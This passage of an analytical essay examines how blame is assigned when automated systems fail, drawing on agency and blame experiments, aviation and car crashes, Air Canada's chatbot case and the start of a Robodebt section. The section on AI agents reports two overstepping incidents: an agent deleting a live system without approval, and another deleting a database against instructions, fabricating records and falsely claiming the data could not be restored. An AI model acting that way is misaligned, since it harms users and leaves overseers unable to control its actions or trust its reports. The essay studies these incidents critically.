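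Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants, who had no particular flying expertise, had to steer an aircraft around other traffic. In the least automated version, software pointed out the obstacle, and the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In the second version the software chose the heading, and in the third it also set the heading, so the participant only had to press the button. In the fourth the software did everything while the participant watched. A message then reported whether the aircraft had avoided the obstacle, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. After each version they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

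The more the software did, the longer the delay seemed and the less participants felt they had caused the manoeuvre. In the first three versions, participants finished by pressing the same button, so the physical act cannot explain the differences between them. Choosing the heading seems to have mattered too. The fourth version is harder to compare because it had no keypress. Participants instead timed the delay from a green light and a sound, which alone could have affected their estimates.

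Psychologists dispute whether binding measures agency. In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to give people matching sights and sounds whether or not they acted intentionally. Binding was equally strong either way, which suggests that people perceive causes and effects as close together, whoever is acting. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* supports an intermediate position. Children and adults perceived the delay before an outcome as shortened when the experimenter caused it, and as shorter still when they caused it themselves.

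Even if a person's own action adds to binding, binding may be a poor guide to how much in control that person feels. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, binding was related to people's ratings of their own agency in only one of six conditions. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant relation between binding and questionnaire scores. A welfare office could not use binding to find out whether a particular clerk feels in control.

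Berberian and colleagues' main result holds despite this dispute, because participants' own ratings fell along with binding. But participants felt they had done less because they actually had, so their ratings were accurate.

### A drone with one permitted action

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied people who had to step in when a machine got into trouble. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone's flight. Near the end of each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

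For the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with a single permitted action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt less able to foresee or understand it. The results did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. An earlier experiment, described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, found a more gradual pattern, in which the sense of agency was weakest with one option, stronger with several and strongest with the most. Both results could be right, because feeling in control of a choice is different from feeling responsible for a crash.

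Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They recognise that this could tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices. The last flight in their experiment illustrates the danger, because nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had picked one of several useless actions felt more responsible for it than people who had been given only one.

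Some participants may instead have been accepting responsibility for earlier crashes, because the statement about "the crash" did not specify which one. People with one permitted action made better decisions on the first nine flights than the other three groups, which did about as well as each other, so those three groups had crashed more drones through their own mistakes.

The article is inconsistent about whether restricting people's choices changed how responsible they thought the AI was. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI and its developer did not differ between the groups. The results section also reports no difference for the developer, but it reports a significant difference for the AI between people who had one available action and people who had six. The test statistic, which grows as the groups' ratings diverge, was 11.35 for the AI's responsibility and 98.87 for the participants'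 own. The evidence that people felt less responsible is therefore much stronger than any evidence that they shifted responsibility to the AI.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they obeyed coercive instructions than when they chose freely. The people who gave the instructions also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. If offices work the same way, the director and the clerk could each feel that the wrongful stop was somebody else's doing.

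### Accepting the machine's answer

A clerk who feels like a bystander may not check the list very carefully. Researchers can detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, only in cases where the machine is wrong and the person could have noticed. Participants in the study by Faas and colleagues rejected every available action in only about 50 of some 2,800 decisions. This is not evidence of automation bias, because rejecting every action would not have saved the drone.

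MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports research on drivers of self-driving cars. The more drivers trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of their surroundings, which they would need to do to take over. They generally accepted that they were responsible for the car, but the strength of their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

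This counts against a proposal discussed in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, that operators fail to retake control partly because they have lost the feeling of agency. It does not refute the proposal, because drivers may not do in an emergency what they intend to do. Trust is also sometimes justified, since a driver whose car almost never fails has good reason to relax.

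Reminding the welfare clerk that she is responsible may therefore achieve little if she believes the list is nearly always right. Her office could measure the bias by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. It could, for instance, add ten files with obvious back pay and count how many she catches. It would also have to give some clerks more than 72 seconds per file to tell whether a clerk who missed an error had trusted the software too much or had run out of time.

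### Sharing the blame with an AI colleague

People's sense of their own agency may affect how they judge others. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, people with a stronger sense of agency judged accidental harms by others more harshly, though this correlation does not establish causation. Most research on blame sets aside such differences between people and instead varies the story participants read.

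Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. An employee's partner was either a colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else. The employee's average share was:

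| Study | Whom participants judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious error | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor error | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

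(The article's own summary table gives the largest difference as 14.2 points, because it lists one average a point higher than the text does.)

The human got a larger share beside an AI in all six comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies (publicly commit to their analyses beforehand), but six differences in the same direction are still unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear what the slider measured. It divided a fixed total, so participants could give the employee more only by giving the partner less. They may have done so because they thought an AI was a poor candidate for blame, not because they thought the employee had acted any worse. The slider also left out the bank's managers and the vendor, so a participant who blamed the manager for pairing an employee with an unreliable system could not show it. In the first study, people with an AI partner still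 gave themselves slightly less than half the total.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as having little autonomy, because it works within limits that others have set, and so look to the human who could have questioned it. In the second study, the employee's share rose by 12.2 points on average, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for less than half of that rise (5.3 points). The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, and participants rated it after they had assigned responsibility, so their ratings may partly have justified a judgement they had already made. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the rise in the employee's share.

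### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave people more parties to blame. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors, and each judged two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

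In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so most often when the company had also contributed to the harm. How much fault participants gave the AI was at most weakly related to whether they thought AI systems could plan or feel pain, which fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding about minds.

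In the second round, the AI's share had to go somewhere. Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for what happens when it goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Their estimate of how often this happened is either 27 or 73 percent, depending on what one thinks should have happened to the AI's share. Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript show why. All three gave the same answer in the first round and different answers in the second:

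| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, so none of it leaked to anyone else. Participant C increased the victim's and the user's shares and even reduced the company's, so blame clearly leaked to the victim and the user.

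Participant B's answer is difficult to interpret. If the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer often must for an employee, its share should have been 55 percent, and 8 of those points went to the victim and the user instead. But B may have removed the AI and kept the other shares in proportion, and by that standard the company's share was not too low. The three remaining parties had 85 points between them before the change, and multiplying each share by 100/85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2, which round to B's answer.

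Blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements (73 percent) by the stricter standard and in 26 of 95 (27 percent) by the proportional one. The second count excludes two judgements that put all the fault on the AI, because they had no other shares to scale up. More participants would not narrow this range, because the two standards were applied to nearly the same answers and differ in how much blame the company should take.

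The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shifted blame, but it may include some who would have changed their minds anyway when asked a second time. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing the legal rule.

Small shifts in blame can cost a victim a lot of money. If the law reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's own fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would get $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

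### The same crime with the roles swapped

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. In their basic story, a man asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack into bank accounts. In another version, he explicitly tells it to hack the accounts. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

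| Who hacked the accounts | Whose idea the hacking was | Blame for the hacker | Blame for the instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The AI's | 74 | 50 |
| AI | The human instructor's | 47 | 87 |
| Human | The human's | 94 | 26 |
| Human | The AI instructor's | 87 | 57 |

People put more blame on the one who chose the crime, whether that was the AI or the man who had asked for money. But in either role, a human got more blame than an AI that had done the same thing. Judgements of who caused the loss followed the same pattern.

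Following orders reduced the AI's blame by 27 points and the human's by only 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order but an AI mostly cannot. They recruited participants for the swapped stories separately, and this group was older on average, so part of the difference between the versions could come from differences between the participants. Those differences are unlikely to explain the 40-point gap in blame between a human and an AI when both followed orders.

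Blame also depended on how the story described the other parties. When the researchers added a developer who had neglected safety testing, people judged the user less harshly, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another study, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although his request was the same. An incident report that listed a payroll interface, a scoring model and a payment scheduler might similarly make the welfare director's role look smaller than a report that mentioned only "the software".

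Carro and Lagnado think their results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans responsible. But the results show only that people find someone to blame. Matthias argued that in some cases nobody deserves blame, so he could reply that the participants blamed people unfairly.

### Why the findings conflict

Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether people blame automated systems more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, a health care study in which they blamed humans and AI about equally, and a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. Nguyen and colleagues add an experiment in which a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, and people blamed the automated system less.

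Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because the findings compare the AI with different people. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, participants gave the AI 74 points of blame and the man who instructed it 50. A human who committed the same crime on his own initiative got 94. People therefore blamed the AI more than the man who instructed it, but less than a human who did the same thing.

| Study | Comparison | What the AI was free to do | Who got more blame |
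|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee with an AI partner and one with a human partner | Unclear, as the team decided jointly | The employee with the AI partner |
| Carro and Lagnado | An AI and its user | Choose the crime | The AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | An AI and its user | Follow an order | The user |
| Carro and Lagnado | An AI hacker and a human hacker | The same as the human | The human |

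The AI's freedom also matters. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had made the decision. Nyilasy and colleagues left this open, and their participants seem to have assumed that the AI had little discretion. But more freedom does not always mean more blame. In a further version of the hacking story, the AI chose the goal of getting money as well as the means, and people blamed it no more than when it had chosen only the means.

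Ratings also depend on whether people are judging themselves or someone else. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave another employee in the same position, a difference about as large as the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI. Someone who compared a study of self-blame with a study of blaming others could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the technology.

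These findings still conflict with Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, in which people who shared a selfish decision felt equally responsible whether their partner was a person or a computer. Those participants had just made a real choice and knew what they had done, so they had less to infer from the kind of partner. They also rated their own responsibility on a separate scale, so a higher rating for themselves did not lower their partner's. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has yet varied one while keeping the other fixed.

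None of these experiments quite matches the case of the welfare clerk, who neither instructed the software nor worked as its equal partner. If blame depends on perceived freedom, people will probably blame her more when told that she could override every stop, and less when told that she had 72 seconds per file.

### What an imagined case leaves out

That prediction depends on what people are told, which the researcher controls in an experiment. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that investigators had confirmed what happened and that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. After a real failure, a company and its customer might argue for years about what happened and whether the AI acted autonomously. The welfare claimant may never learn that a director chose the threshold, in which case she cannot blame the director.

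Accepting blame in these studies also has no real consequences. A participant who takes 56 points of responsibility for an imaginary loan error will not lose her job, and she might accept less responsibility if she could. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said, not whether they would apologise, report an error or accept a penalty. Faas and colleagues' participants did make decisions under time pressure, but the drone crashes were not real.

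The mock jurors read a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to agree on a verdict. Real verdicts cannot directly test the mock jurors' results, because real jurors are never asked how much they blame the AI.

Even the reasons participants give may be unreliable. In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues showed their mock jurors how each division of fault would affect the money. Few changed their answers enough to alter who had to pay. One who did raised the company's share from 10 percent to 51, the threshold at which it could have to pay the user's share too. This participant's explanation assumed that the company had given the user reason to believe the data would be safe, which the story did not say.

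Elish's "moral crumple zone" is the claim that the nearest operator takes the blame when employers, investigators and courts have their own reasons to prefer one culprit to another. Participants who rate blame on a slider in an experiment have no such reasons.

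## Accidents, lawsuits and incidents: who was held to account

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can protect a complicated machine the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing part of the force of a crash. When the system fails, journalists, managers and officials focus on an operator who had little control over it, and the technology's reputation is preserved. A company may do this deliberately, but the design of the system and the first news reports can also cause it without anyone planning it.

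One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

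The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine were not blamed for its overdoses. Elish points out that their patients' pain was their only sign of a malfunction, and that newspapers reported the overdoses only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the days after a highly publicised accident.

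### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

On an A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Normally the computers override any input that would cause a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. That night, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measurements no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode without the stall protection the pilots were used to. While the captain was resting, two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand with unreliable speed readings.

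The less experienced co-pilot was flying, and he pulled the nose up. His colleague asked him several times to descend, and he partly did, but the aircraft had climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. It stalled within about a minute. Recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down, but he mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

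The co-pilots knew part of what was wrong. One of them said after 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, although neither mentioned it. But no message on their screens showed that the computers had detected conflicting speeds, and the aircraft did not display the angle at which its wings met the air. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there.

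The design of the warning made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle readings and the warning stopped, even though the pilot was doing the wrong thing and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When he did push the nose down, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Investigators are less sure about the role of the *flight director*, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that show how to steer. The crossbars kept disappearing and reappearing, and BEA thinks they may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. The flight recorder did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying. It did not store the crossbars' position either, so investigators had to reconstruct it. The trade publication AIN headlined its article *Final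 AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (AIN, 2012). "Slavishly" puts the blame on the pilot, even though, according to the same headline, the display was directing him to pitch up.

BEA listed inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. It attributed these to the training, the warnings, the missing display and the failure of everyone involved to learn from earlier incidents. Elish found that American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN, for example, reported that the pilots had not known how to react, and mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the probes could ice up. Airbus and Air France had begun to replace the probes, and the first aircraft got its new ones two days before the crash.

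Elish traces this account to the way regulators and manufacturers treat automation. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an aviation expert who promised that an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. An autopilot counts as working correctly for certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, if the handover itself leads to an accident, only the pilot can have failed.

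### Seventeen years in the French courts

The pilots were dead, so the French criminal case concerned Airbus and Air France. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, another panel sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

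In a summary of its reasons, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court found four faults by Airbus:

- it had not provided a message explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds;
- it had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, although experts said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet;
- it had rated the loss of speed readings as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft;
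- it had been slow to inform airlines about the icing.

Air France had not trained its crews adequately or learned enough from the icing incidents they reported in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected outright the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

In its summary, the court describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which sounds much stronger. The two statements are compatible if the court saw the pilots' mistakes as a result of the companies' negligence. The summary suggests that it did, because the court found that Air France's failure to inform its crews had prevented the pilots from reacting properly.

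Each company must pay the maximum fine of €225,000, or about €2,000 per death for the two combined. Both said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' submissions. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment as an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

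The convictions show that a court can reach a very different conclusion from the one in the headlines, though in this case it took 17 years. They do not refute Elish, who was writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside.

### When the operator really is at fault

One objection to Elish is that operators sometimes deserve the blame. Airlines employ pilots partly to take over when equipment fails, and this pilot pulled the stick back while a synthetic voice repeated "stall". Calling every operator who fails a moral crumple zone would excuse carelessness.

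Elish agrees that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She describes the circumstances in which crumple zones tend to form but gives no test for whether a particular operator deserves blame.

Medsker and Virmani argue that a person who supervises an AI agent needs to know why it proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action is reversible. The supervisor also needs enough time to assess the action and a power to refuse it that the system enforces. Someone who has all of this and still approves an obvious error is at fault. The clerk in the invented welfare office has a working override but too little information and time to use it well.

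If most other competent people also fail in the same position, the remedy probably lies in the design or the training. The evidence from Air France 447 is mixed. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, which suggests the training was inadequate. But the Air France crews who met the same icing in 2008 and 2009 had incidents but did not crash.

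The term "moral crumple zone" is most useful when an operator made a real mistake, but it distracts people from the mistakes of others who had more control, so the operator gets a disproportionate share of the blame.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, Elish recounts, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of seeking charges against the employee. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

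In its final report, from November 2019, the NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of test drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. The car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

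Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the driver with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family on terms it did not disclose.

The driver had a working brake and several seconds to use it, so she was at fault in a way that the Air France pilots perhaps were not. But people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs intervention, as Bainbridge had pointed out decades earlier, and Uber gave her that job. Google's designers had seen the same problem and, according to Elish, gave up on cars that would hand over to a person only in the hardest situations. Uber had more control over the danger than the driver did, yet only she faced criminal punishment.

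### Air Canada's chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a far smaller dispute, a small claim, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay.

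The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who was summing up Air Canada's position on its chatbot. Medsker and Virmani present it as the airline's own description. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. By that argument, it would not have been liable for a human employee's mistake either. Rivers called the airline's position "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

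Rivers treated the case as *negligent misrepresentation*. He found that the airline owed its customer reasonable care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that the customer had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site, but Rivers found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

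Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need to know. The airline's duty concerned what it told its customers, so it did not matter whether the information came from a fixed page or from software that nobody could fully explain. Air Canada might have done better with a better-prepared defence, since it relied on the terms of its contract but never produced them.

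### Tesla and a dropped phone

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

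In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla has to pay more than $42 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately, and he settled. Like the mock jurors once they had learned the legal rule, the real jury could not assign fault to the software itself.

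Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car was not defective, that the company had given extensive warnings and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Tesla had always maintained that Autopilot was no substitute for the driver's attention, but the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that the company made bold claims when describing the features. Elish had noticed the same combination in 2015, when Elon Musk said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but must not give up responsibility.

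Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request in February 2026 and said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Observers expected Tesla to appeal, so it may end up paying less, or nothing.

The case for blaming McGee was stronger than the case for blaming the Air France pilots, because he chose to look away from the road. The jury found him mostly at fault but also found that Tesla had contributed. Courts can reach this kind of result when they divide fault by percentage. A criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, and the driver was the only defendant in the Arizona case.

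### AI agents that delete things

Companies also have to explain what happened when an AI agent with access to their systems does something nobody asked for. Medsker and Virmani describe two such incidents, one of which happened at Amazon in December 2025. The company's programming agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect in a tool that shows customers their computing costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without anyone's approval, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate.

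According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon had a rule that two people must approve the kind of change that caused the outage, but had never extended it to AI agents. Whoever was in charge of the rule could have prevented the outage, although the engineer could not have stopped it once the deletion had begun. Medsker and Virmani therefore go too far in seeing the engineer as a moral crumple zone for a failure that no human could have prevented. Their account also relies on an incident database and a company's blog, so it is weaker evidence than a court's findings.

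The other incident involved Jason Lemkin, who was trying out a programming agent from the company Replit in 2025. He had told it not to touch live data, but on the ninth day it deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It also generated over 4,000 fictitious user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent answered that he could not, but he managed to restore it himself. Replit's chief executive then announced several changes, including separating test systems from live ones.

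Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", while Replit changed its product, which was probably more useful to the next customer. But each company chose for itself what to disclose and repair. This falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, since neither had to answer to an outside forum. A customer who wanted to know whether "user error" was a fair description would have had to rely on Amazon's own account.

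The false answer about restoring the data also poses a problem for investigators. The BEA could compare what the pilots said with a flight recorder, but an AI agent asked to explain its own failure may invent an explanation. Medsker and Virmani therefore want companies to keep unalterable logs of what agents do.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who had control | Who got the blame first | Who finally paid or answered |
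|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | The co-pilots over the stick; Airbus and Air France over warnings and training | The pilots | Airbus and Air France, subject to appeal |
| Uber | The driver over the brake; Uber over software and staffing | The driver | The driver (probation); Uber (private settlement) |
| Air Canada | The airline | The passenger, for not following the correct procedure | The airline |
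| Tesla | The driver over the car; Tesla over the design and warnings | The driver | Tesla, subject to appeal; the driver (settlement) |
| Amazon's Kiro | Amazon over permissions and approval rules | The engineer | No outside body in Medsker and Virmani's account |
| Replit | Replit over safeguards; the customer over instructions | The agent, in news headlines | Replit, voluntarily |

In the first five cases, the person blamed first was close to the failure but had little influence over how the system worked. Displacement of responsibility therefore happens outside the laboratory too. But it failed, at least partly, in the three cases where a court or tribunal could examine the company's conduct and order it to pay. A responsibility gap isn't needed to explain any of the six cases, because somebody had plausibly been careless in each.

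These cases cannot show how often responsibility is displaced. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, and accidents become famous when many people die or the technology is new. Lawsuits are even less representative. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial. The Benavides plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million, and the public learned how a jury would divide the fault only because Tesla refused. Few people who lose a few hundred dollars to a chatbot's mistake will pursue an airline for more than a year, as Moffatt did.

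Who is held to account also depends on whether the evidence survives and who collects it. Searchers took 23 months to recover Flight 447's recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. Without them, BEA could not have reconstructed what the crew heard and did. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving cars that attributed all but one accident to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. Google's classification of fault is not enough to establish whether they did.

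Operators who prevent an accident seldom appear in these records. A pilot who calmly recovers from a blocked probe produces at most an incident report. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, but famous crashes are a poor basis for judging pilots or autopilots because they include only flights on which both failed.

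## Automated decisions in welfare and warfare

A crash or a lawsuit usually concerns one failure, but a government that uses software to make decisions about a whole population can repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times before anyone is held responsible. Australia's welfare department did this with a simple rule. Journalists say that Israel's army did something comparable in Gaza, with software whose workings remain secret.

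### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office often has only an annual total. From 2015, the Department of Human Services looked for recipients whose tax records did not match the earnings they had reported. If a recipient did not explain the difference, the department often divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. This method is called *income averaging*, and the scheme that relied on it became known as Robodebt.

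Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. Suppose instead a man is out of work for the first half of the year and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. He then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. To keep the sums simple, assume a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

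| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What averaging says he earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$550 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$550 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$100 | Not claimed |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid him by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850, even though he has reported his income correctly and owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, explains in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

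Before Robodebt, a mismatch prompted staff to investigate, and they could ask an employer for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove that the averaged figure was wrong, although the law required the department to establish that a debt existed. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* report notes that the department pursued supposed overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. Those who could not find them, or never received the letter, could end up with a debt. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

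Removing the staff check let the department pursue far more people. It had carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year by hand, and it planned about 783,000 for 2016–17.

### Warnings, totals and consequences

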